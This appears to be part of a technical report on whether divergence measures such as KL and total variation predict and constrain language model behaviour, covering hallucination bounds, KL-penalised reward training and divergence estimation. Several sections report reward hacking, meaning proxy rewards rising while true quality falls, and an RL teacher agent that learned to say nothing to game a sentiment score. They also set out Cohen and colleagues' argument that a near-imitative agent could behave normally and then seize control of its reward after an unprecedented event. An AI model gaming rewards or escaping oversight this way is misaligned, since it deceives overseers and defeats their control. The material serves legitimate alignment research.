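A model can move closer to its target in KL divergence while its coverage gets worse. Suppose a puzzle has two possible answers, A and B. The target picks A for 90% of puzzles and B for the rest, according to a rule too hard for the model to learn. Early in training, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Later it learns the overall frequencies and gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 on every puzzle, even on those where the target picks B.

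| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Correct on one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ | 0% | 10% |
| Correct at least once in ten attempts | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The later model is much better for someone who takes the first answer, but the early model is better with ten attempts because it still tries B often enough.

Chen and colleagues observed this in a small transformer that had to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight middle layers of four nodes. Six of these layers had only one node that led onwards, and the other two offered a choice between an odd and an even node. This gave four valid paths, and the target was always one of them. In 90% of the graphs, the target path matched odd nodes to odd layers and even nodes to even layers, and in the other 10% it did the opposite. Each graph contained a clue to which rule applied,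 but the clue was too hard for the model to learn.

Over 50,000 training steps, the KL divergence fell steadily. The coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, as improving on the common rule made the model worse at the rarer one. For small N, KL and coverage predicted the success of best-of-N about equally well. For large N, coverage was the better predictor, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best one.

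Another experiment varied the number of middle layers in the graphs from 8 to 24. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the path, but the coverage profile did not. About 5% of the graphs followed a rule that the model never learned, and these graphs offered more choices as they got longer. The model's errors on them therefore added more to the KL divergence, whereas the coverage profile counts each missed output only once.

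These tasks were artificial and designed to bring out the effect. Coverage of whole sequences can also mislead, because it counts differences in wording. At N = 8, the harmless model that differed from its target only in how often it wrote "don't" fails to cover 46% of the target's answers, while the model that gives dangerous drug advice covers all of them. When only the final answer matters, Chen and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of that answer alone.

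### What scaling experiments show

On real text, loss often predicts benchmark scores well when the training data stays the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from one collection, Dolma-3. Some models saw each document once, others saw it up to dozens of times, and others also trained on paraphrases written by another model. The models' average scores on five benchmarks fell on a single curve when plotted against loss on unseen text, so two models with the same loss had about the same average score, whatever their size and however they had reached that loss.

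The same was true of harder benchmarks such as school mathematics and programming. These small models could solve hardly any of the problems, so Qin and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct solution. This measure is also a loss on text, so it is less surprising that it followed the first loss.

Other work suggests that the pattern is broader. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models trained on the same data had equal capabilities when they had equal loss, even if they differed in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The same-data condition makes sense because a loss averages over everything in the training text. If one collection is rich in computer code and another has almost none, two models could reach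 the same loss by being good at different things.

The finding on architectures seems to conflict with the result that the LSTM beat transformers even though the transformers had a lower loss. But the LSTM's task was unusual because the prompts were unlike anything in its training documents and the data happened to suit the LSTM's design. Benchmarks written in ordinary language are closer to what the loss measures.

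Changing the architecture often changes the loss too, which makes the architecture's separate effect hard to see. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) changed how a transformer combines and rescales the signals passing between its layers, which let them train networks more than 1,000 layers deep. The new design had a lower loss than the standard one and did better in every area they tested, with the largest gain, 16.5%, in mathematics and code. The comparison shows that an improvement in loss can benefit some tasks much more than others, but because the losses differed, it can't show whether the architecture helped in any way other than lowering the loss.

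A stable link between loss and scores doesn't make scores easy to forecast. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. On the others, scores may stay at chance and then jump, or fall as models grow. Even if all models lie on the same curve of score against loss, you can't predict scores on one side of a sharp bend from measurements on the other.

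Even the loss is hard to predict from small models that haven't been tuned carefully. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, from 4 million to 34 million parameters, they could see no trend in the loss. With 64 combinations a trend was visible, and with 256 it was accurate enough to extrapolate to a model with 268 million parameters. Differences between badly tuned models may therefore be mostly due to the tuning.

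The link weakens when developers train the model further, as they do with nearly every model that the public uses. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied a setting called weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. They then fine-tuned each model on reasoning and language tasks and compared the results. Three versions of a model with a billion parameters, trained on the same data, had these losses:

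| Weight decay | Loss before fine-tuning | Reasoning scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.6088 | lowest |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | noticeably higher |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | noticeably higher |

Forward KL per token differs by 0.098 nats between the top and bottom rows. Over a text of 2,000 tokens, this adds up to 195 nats, which is very large compared with the bounds in earlier sections. The model further from its training distribution still learned the new tasks better.

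Three experiments with less data gave similar results. For models with half a billion or a billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.5 or 0.6 gave the lowest loss, but 1.0 gave the best scores after fine-tuning. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 1.0 was best for both. Han and colleagues suspect that stronger weight decay makes a network's internal representations simpler and easier to adapt. They found that linear classifiers using these representations identified a text's sentiment and topic more accurately when weight decay was stronger.

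In their experiments, models with lower loss did tend to score better overall, but each group had at most ten models, so they regard the correlations as only suggestive. They also warn that for much larger models, or ones trained for much longer, the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh the benefit of adaptability.

The experiments support using the loss to choose between base models that were trained on the same data and will be used without further training. They give much less reason to trust the loss when the data differs or the models will be trained further. None of the experiments establishes a bound. The single curve that Qin and colleagues found is an observation about average scores, and it does not limit how a model might behave in ways that no benchmark measures.

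### Imitating a target that makes mistakes

Even if training could reduce the distance to zero, the model would only be as good as its target. If 30% of the web pages that answer some medical question repeat a myth, a model that matches them perfectly will repeat it 30% of the time, and improving the match only brings a model's rate closer to that figure.

Removing every false statement from the training text would not always solve this. A model close to the cleaned distribution in TV would rarely state a falsehood, but Kalai and colleagues prove that for some kinds of facts, no training method can get a model that close.

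Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of true answers to a question and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The target $P$ gives only true answers. From the model $Q$ one can build a simple test of truth, which accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Try this test on a mixture that is half answers from the target and half false answers picked evenly from $E$, and let $c$ be its error rate. Then

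$$Q(E) \;\ge\; 2c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where δ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the target give to the set of accepted answers. To see why, note that $2c$ is the share of true answers the test rejects plus the share of false ones it accepts. The model gives each accepted false answer a probability above $1/|E|$, so their share is at most the probability the model gives them. The share of true answers the test rejects differs by at most δ from the probability the model gives to all rejected answers. That probability consists of rejected false answers and of true ones with at most $1/|E|$ each.

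Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who never appears in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model has learned nothing that helps it tell them apart. Any test is wrong half the time on average, so $c$ is one half. If δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, of the time. A model that gives every date the same probability has about this error rate.

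Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated when δ is small, which is a much weaker property than being close to the target. The model that guesses dates evenly has a δ of zero, but its TV distance from the target is 364/365. They argue that ordinary training tends to produce calibrated models, because if a model gave the accepted answers too much or too little total probability, a simple rescaling would lower its loss.

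How often this matters depends on how many facts a model has to guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that, for arbitrary facts, a calibrated model's error rate is at least close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. The number of facts seen once is a standard way to estimate how many a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in a large training set appear only once, a base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Because the target makes no errors, the model's TV from the target must be at least as large as its error rate.

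The argument covers facts with no pattern behind them. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that the training text repeats many times. Models make mistakes about these too, so those mistakes must have other causes, such as a network that can't represent the rule or errors in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues don't regard false statements as inevitable in a finished system, since a model could say when it doesn't know. A program that looks up answers in a reliable database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Their theorem allows for this because such a program is not calibrated in their sense. If the target always states the correct birthday, a model that always says "I don't know" has a δ of 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Its TV from the target is also 1, the largest possible, and its forward KL is infinite. By every distance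 in this report, the model that guesses at random is at least as close to the target as the one that always says "I don't know".

Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess that is 10% likely to be right gains 0.1 points on average. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each test and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points, and the same guess loses 2.6 points on average. Answering then raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

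## Does a limit on divergence keep an optimised model close to a trusted one?

Developers who want a model to admit ignorance, or to refuse dangerous requests, often train it further with rewards. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. Then they train the language model to write answers that score highly. Because the scores are only estimates of what people want, developers commonly add a penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. They hope the penalty will keep the new model close to behaviour they already trust.

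### Reward training as matching a target

If $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the reference model and $r(y)$ the reward for answer $y$, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The penalty is a reverse KL divergence, and β sets the price of each nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. This happens even if the rewards are perfect. With the penalty, the best policy is

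$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second part depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, reward training is another attempt to match a target distribution. It can fail because the target is wrong or because training doesn't reach it.

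If the reference model answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 60% of the time, "I don't know" 20% and "Sydney" 20%, and the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, then the target probabilities at β = 1 are 86%, 11% and 4%. At β = 0.5, the probability of "Sydney" falls to 0.6%. But if the reward model wrongly scores "Sydney" at 2, its target probability at β = 0.5 is 70%, so a model that matched the target perfectly would be wrong three and a half times as often as the reference model.

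### Why optimisation changes the question

The bounds in earlier sections allowed bad behaviour, but nothing pushed the model towards it. A divergence of 2 nats could come entirely from a preference for "don't" over "do not". Reward training moves probability to whichever outputs raise the reward most for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Under a limit of $k$ nats, the trained model can do in every output something that the reference model does with probability $e^{-k}$. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a behaviour found in about one of every 22,000 outputs to become one found in all of them.

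Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward to stand in for human judgement and trained a "proxy" reward model to predict it. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), the proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence as training moved the model away from the reference, while the gold reward eventually fell. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties increased the proxy reward at a given divergence, but not the true reward.

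A limit on total variation distance (TV) would do worse than a KL limit. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises a reward under a TV limit, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely. If any other action had gained probability, the agent could shift some of that gain to a better-scoring action without increasing the TV. In the earlier example, human traders choose a crash-causing trade once in a million decisions. A TV limit of 0.01 lets the agent choose it about once in a hundred, even if the reference is the traders' exact distribution. A KL limit at least restricts rarer actions more tightly and rules out anything the reference never does.

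### Close to the imitation, far from the person

In practice, the reference is a model trained to imitate people. Keeping a policy close to a good imitation in KL divergence doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the people, because KL divergence, unlike TV, doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with coin flips. Let heads stand for a disaster, and let the trusted coin never land heads. For any ε up to 1, let the imitation land heads with probability ε/2, and let the optimised policy copy the imitation exactly. Then

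$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{optimised}\,\|\,\text{imitation}) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{imitation}) = -\log(1-\varepsilon/2) \le \varepsilon,$$

but KL(optimised‖trusted) is infinite, because the optimised coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

An optimiser can make the difference much larger. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads and the imitation lands heads once in a thousand flips. The imitation's forward KL from the trusted coin is only 0.001 nats, but an optimised coin allowed 0.37 nats of KL from the imitation can land heads once in ten flips. Training the imitation lowers KL(trusted‖imitation), which increases only slightly when the imitation gives small probabilities to things the trusted person never does. The penalty then limits KL(optimised‖imitation), but neither step limits KL(optimised‖trusted).

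Max-divergence, the largest log ratio between two distributions, obeys a triangle inequality because log ratios add. But this limits how far the optimised model can be from the trusted person only if the imitation has a finite max-divergence from that person, and imitation training doesn't ensure that.

### Novel situations

A better imitator may not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem applies even to an ideal one, Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every program that could predict the person's actions, gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person. An agent then maximises some reward under a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is a bad sign, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward itself.

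Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, such as the clock reaching a certain year. Once $E$ happens, there is a policy π that earns more than any chosen reward level $v$ below the maximum, and its divergence from the imitator ξ over the rest of the agent's life is at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the reward function, $\xi(h)$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant.

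The proof builds a double for every program the imitator considers. The double makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then follows π. Writing it takes at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two, because their predictions have been identical. When $E$ arrives, at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict π, so for every sequence of actions

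$$\xi(\text{actions}) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi(\text{actions}).$$

The log ratio is at most Δ bits for every sequence, so its average, the KL divergence, is also at most Δ bits. The limit on every sequence also means that π meets a max-divergence limit of Δ bits, so a quantilizer built on this imitator could have the same problem.

Suppose Δ is 200 bits, or 139 nats. Over a million actions, this averages about 0.00014 nats per action, which would look like almost perfect imitation. The agent can also behave normally until $E$ happens and use the allowed divergence afterwards.

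The training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular time step is itself an unprecedented event, and some very large numbers, such as a trillion, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

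The theorem depends on strong idealisations. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a real network may give much less weight than Solomonoff induction does to strange programs that change behaviour after some event. The theorem also shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training would find it. The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ could be large, since the probability of a long history may take many bits to write down. Cohen and colleagues reply that $v$ can be chosen to make the product a simple number, though this may reduce the reward. They see Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about systems that come closer to it.

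### The silent teacher

To test whether parts of the argument apply in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, generated the student's lines and served as the reference for the teacher. The agent earned more reward when a small sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's design capped its total KL divergence from this reference at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

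With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more rewards. With 10 nats, the limit ruled out complete silence, but the agent used most of the allowed divergence to move in that direction. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several empty lines, the base model assigns a higher probability to more of them.

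GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's teacher above the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat teacher in 89%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent diverged from real people by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of the base model that imitates them.

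Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the limit on total divergence did not make the agent behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A small divergence per token therefore doesn't rule out a permanent change in behaviour if the total limit is large enough to allow one.

The experiment covers only one artificial task and six training runs. The researchers discarded a seventh run because the agent had learned too little. Silence is a simple behaviour, but not because it maximises the reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. It does show that an optimiser can shift an imitative model towards a simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with little divergence from the original model.

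### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the models of the trusted person that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two models remain, one giving "stop" a probability of 0.7 and "continue" 0.3, and the other giving them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator gives "stop" 0.4 and "continue" 0.3, and it requests help from a person with the remaining probability of 0.3.

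If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Every log ratio between the optimised policy and the imitator is then at least as large as the one between the policy and the person, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{optimised}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\text{optimised}\,\|\,\text{person}).$$

Limiting the left-hand side now also limits the right-hand side. If the person would never do something, the optimised policy can't do it either.

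The imitator must keep a large set of models for this to work. To be 99% sure of never dropping the correct model, it must set its cutoff for relative weight below a hundredth of the correct model's prior weight. If a program that predicts the person takes a billion bits to write, that prior weight is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Such a large set will contain many models that disagree, and each disagreement leads to more requests for help.

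An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that the requests become rarer, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. But the decline can be slow. A probability that falls as $t^{-0.4}$ meets this condition, for example, and an agent with that probability would still ask about once every 250 steps after a million steps. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, since the collection may miss an important possibility. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses human performance.

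### Heavy-tailed rewards

A divergence penalty can fail even if the reference model is the trusted policy itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true quality plus an error and examines the case where the error is occasionally enormous. In the paper, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

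Their construction takes all outputs with a reward above some threshold $t$, scales up their probabilities until they total $c/t$, and scales down the rest. These outputs each earn more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr_0(r>t)},$$

where $\Pr_0$ is the probability under the reference model. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises.

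For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1, and $c$ is 10. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, the log of the average probability ratio.

| Threshold | Probability above it, before | After | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
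| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

A larger $c$ gives a larger gain. Raising the probability in the second row to one in a thousand gains 1,500 points with a divergence of 0.03 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of $e^{-x}$ of exceeding $x$, the change in the first row would gain 10 points with a divergence of about 10 nats.

To apply this to a language model, Kwa and colleagues reweight complete texts according to their reward and derive next-token probabilities from the reweighted distribution. The reweighting leaves the relative probabilities of texts with the same reward unchanged, so the KL divergence between the text distributions is no larger than that between the reward distributions. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed, the change in average quality approaches zero as the KL divergence does. The proxy reward can then rise without limit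 while the answers get no better.

These policies are possible solutions, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might allow true quality to grow too. They expect worse results when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the divergence constant.

Their own measurements are also fairly reassuring. They examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to classify. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring one in 1% of its outputs would diverge from the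 trusted model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is itself light-tailed with no upper bound. But independence probably fails in practice. Suppose true quality is normally distributed and the reward model is accurate except on mediocre answers, within one standard deviation of the average, where it makes large random errors. The answers with the highest rewards will then mostly be mediocre ones that the reward model happened to overrate. As one selects for higher rewards, the average quality of the selected answers levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but selection favours the best of the mediocre answers.) They suspect that this kind of dependence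 explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

Other tasks may have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would keep the tail light but would also teach it to ignore very large losses.

### Limiting a stricter divergence

In the table above, KL falls from the first row to the second while the Rényi divergence rises. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 caps the gain in reward when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not the power law in the table. A limit of order 2 still caps the gain for that power law because the reward has a finite variance.

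They compared the two penalties on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the ranking of answers. They then scored the model's answers with a stronger reward model not used in training. With a KL penalty, this score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. They found a similar contrast when they trained a model to exploit weaknesses in a reward model.

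Part of the difference may be due to a stronger penalty. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi penalty for a given change in the model was always at least as large as the KL penalty. They also say that widely used reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiments show what could happen with heavy tails, but not how common heavy tails are.

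### Best-of-N

Best-of-$N$ sampling from the reference model also raises the reward, without further training. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Many papers have stated this limit as the exact value, but the divergence can be much smaller. If there are two equally likely answers, it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large $N$ is, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats at $N$ = 1,000.

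To derive the formula, replace each answer's reward by its rank, a number $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $N$ ranks has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

When a single answer has a sizeable probability, it covers a range of ranks. Converting ranks into answers then discards information, which can lower the divergence but can't raise it.

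The density $Nu^{N-1}$ is never above $N$, so no answer becomes more than $N$ times as likely. If the reference model gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers, best-of-100 does so at most once in 10,000, even if the reward model gives those instructions its highest score. This bound is much stronger than the one the KL divergence implies. The formula gives 3.6 nats for $N$ = 100, and a policy with that divergence could give dangerous instructions 31% of the time.

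Any limit on max-divergence protects common behaviour much less than rare behaviour. Mroueh's formula gives a total variation distance of up to 0.945 between best-of-100 and the reference model.

### How much reward a nat can buy

The square-root pattern that Gao and colleagues observed is close to a theorem. Mroueh proves that if the reward under the reference model is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then for any policy π

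$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\big| \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

For rewards with an upper and lower limit, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of this form, but most reward models have no such limits. When rewards are normally distributed with σ = 1, best-of-100 sampling raises the average reward by 2.51 points, close to the bound of 2.69. For rewards with somewhat heavier tails, such as exponential ones, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

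The inequality also applies to true quality if it is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference model. The average quality of a policy 2 nats away is then at most 2σ below the reference model's, whatever flaws the reward model has. But rare disasters make σ very large. Suppose the reference model causes a catastrophe once in a million outputs, and each catastrophe loses a million points. Its expected loss is one point, but σ has to be about 190,000, so the bound allows a policy 2 nats away an expected loss of up to about 380,000 points.

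Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, go from an upper bound to an exact result. If training reaches the best policy $\pi^*$ for a penalty β, the gain in reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

This follows from the formula for $\pi^*$, which gives $r/\beta - \log Z$ as the log ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_0$. Averaging this log ratio over each distribution gives the two divergences, and $\log Z$ cancels when we add them. For the question about Australia's capital with the correct rewards and β = 1, the divergences are 0.173 and 0.244, and the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.82.

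For normally distributed rewards, the result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues matches the square-root bound exactly, although they write that it disproves the square-root pattern. Both divergences are $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ in this case, so the gain is $\sigma^2/\beta$. For other rewards, the best possible gain can be smaller than the bound.

They also show how to estimate the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence before any training, using only answers from the reference model and their rewards. Fewer than a thousand answers per prompt were typically enough. On two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely, best-of-$N$ came close to this best trade-off at every KL divergence they tested. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, gained much less reward for the same divergence.

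A policy at this limit scores as high as possible on whatever the reward model measures. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error in the reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) magnifies the error. At β = 0.5, overrating an answer by 2 points makes it about 55 times as likely relative to the others. Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and average to zero, but not if they share the same bias. The estimate of the trade-off can also miss rare flaws. If the reward model greatly overrates a kind of answer that the reference model gives once in a million answers, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none, but an optimiser could still learn to produce them.

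## Can the distance be measured in practice?

A theorem that assumes a KL divergence of 2 nats is useful only to someone who can check that assumption. Checking it is fairly easy with access to the probabilities from both distributions, much harder when the target is human text, and close to impossible when only outputs are available.

### When both models' probabilities are available

Anyone who holds the weights of two models can compute the probability that each gives to any text, but there are too many texts to add up the whole KL formula. The usual solution is to draw $M$ texts from $P$ and average their log ratios:

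$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{P(y^{(m)})}{Q(y^{(m)})}.$$

This estimate is right on average, and its variance is the variance of a single log ratio divided by $M$. But *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that it is often noisy and can be negative, although the true KL divergence never is. In the example of Australia's capital, reverse KL is 0.140 nats. A single answer drawn from the model gives an estimate of −0.154 if it is "Canberra", −0.223 if it is "I don't know" and 1.386 if it is "Sydney", so four in five such estimates are negative. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 3,900 answers.

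A common way to prevent negative estimates, which Schulman proposed in 2020, is to add $Q(y)/P(y) - 1$ to each log ratio. This term averages to zero, but it can be very large for a text that $Q$ produces far more often than $P$ does.

Amini and colleagues draw texts in the usual way, but at each position they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, and add up the results. By the chain rule, the total is still right on average. It depends only on which beginnings the sample contains, and no longer on which token happened to follow each one. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than the plain method's. It takes little extra computation, because the models compute all the next-token probabilities anyway. If the three answers about Australia are single tokens, every draw gives exactly 0.140.

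The experiment compared the methods on a GPT-2 model before and after it was fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The KL divergence averaged 6.76 over 512 prompts. With one text per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain method and 0.11 for the new one, so the new method needs about half as many texts for the same precision. Schulman's version gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

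The same access allows a direct estimate of total variation distance, since

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\Big[\max\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\Big)\Big].$$

Each draw contributes a number between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 draws are enough to estimate TV to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many outputs are possible.

Sampling can still miss rare differences. Suppose the model does something once in a million outputs that the target never does, which makes reverse KL infinite. A sample of 10,000 outputs will contain no example of this 99% of the time, and the plain estimate will then look small. The method of Amini and colleagues also counts tokens that were possible but not drawn, so it would detect the difference if the behaviour starts with a token that could follow one of the sampled beginnings. Sampling can't give an upper limit on max-divergence,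 because the sample may not include the worst output.

### How far apart real models are

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) had many models score the same 10,000 texts, which averaged 972 bytes. They estimated the KL divergence between two models as, in effect, half the variance of the log ratio across these texts. The last column below converts their figures to nats for a text of average length. Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

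| Models compared | Bits per byte | Nats per text |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 | 7–34 |
| Same design and data, different random seeds | about 0.1 | 67 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | 270 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation (median) | 0.44 | 297 |
| Two models of the same type (median) | 0.95 | 640 |
| Any two models (median) | 2.2 | 1,480 |

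These values are much larger than those that give useful guarantees. At 0.1 bits per byte, the divergence between two models that differ only in their random seed reaches 2 nats after 29 bytes, or about five words, and Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous at that point.

The figures are rough. The half-variance formula is exact if the log ratios are normally distributed over texts drawn from one of the two models, but these texts came from a collection of existing documents. A few texts on which the two models disagree strongly can also dominate the variance. Kishino and colleagues got similar values from other random samples of the same collection but did not test other kinds of text.

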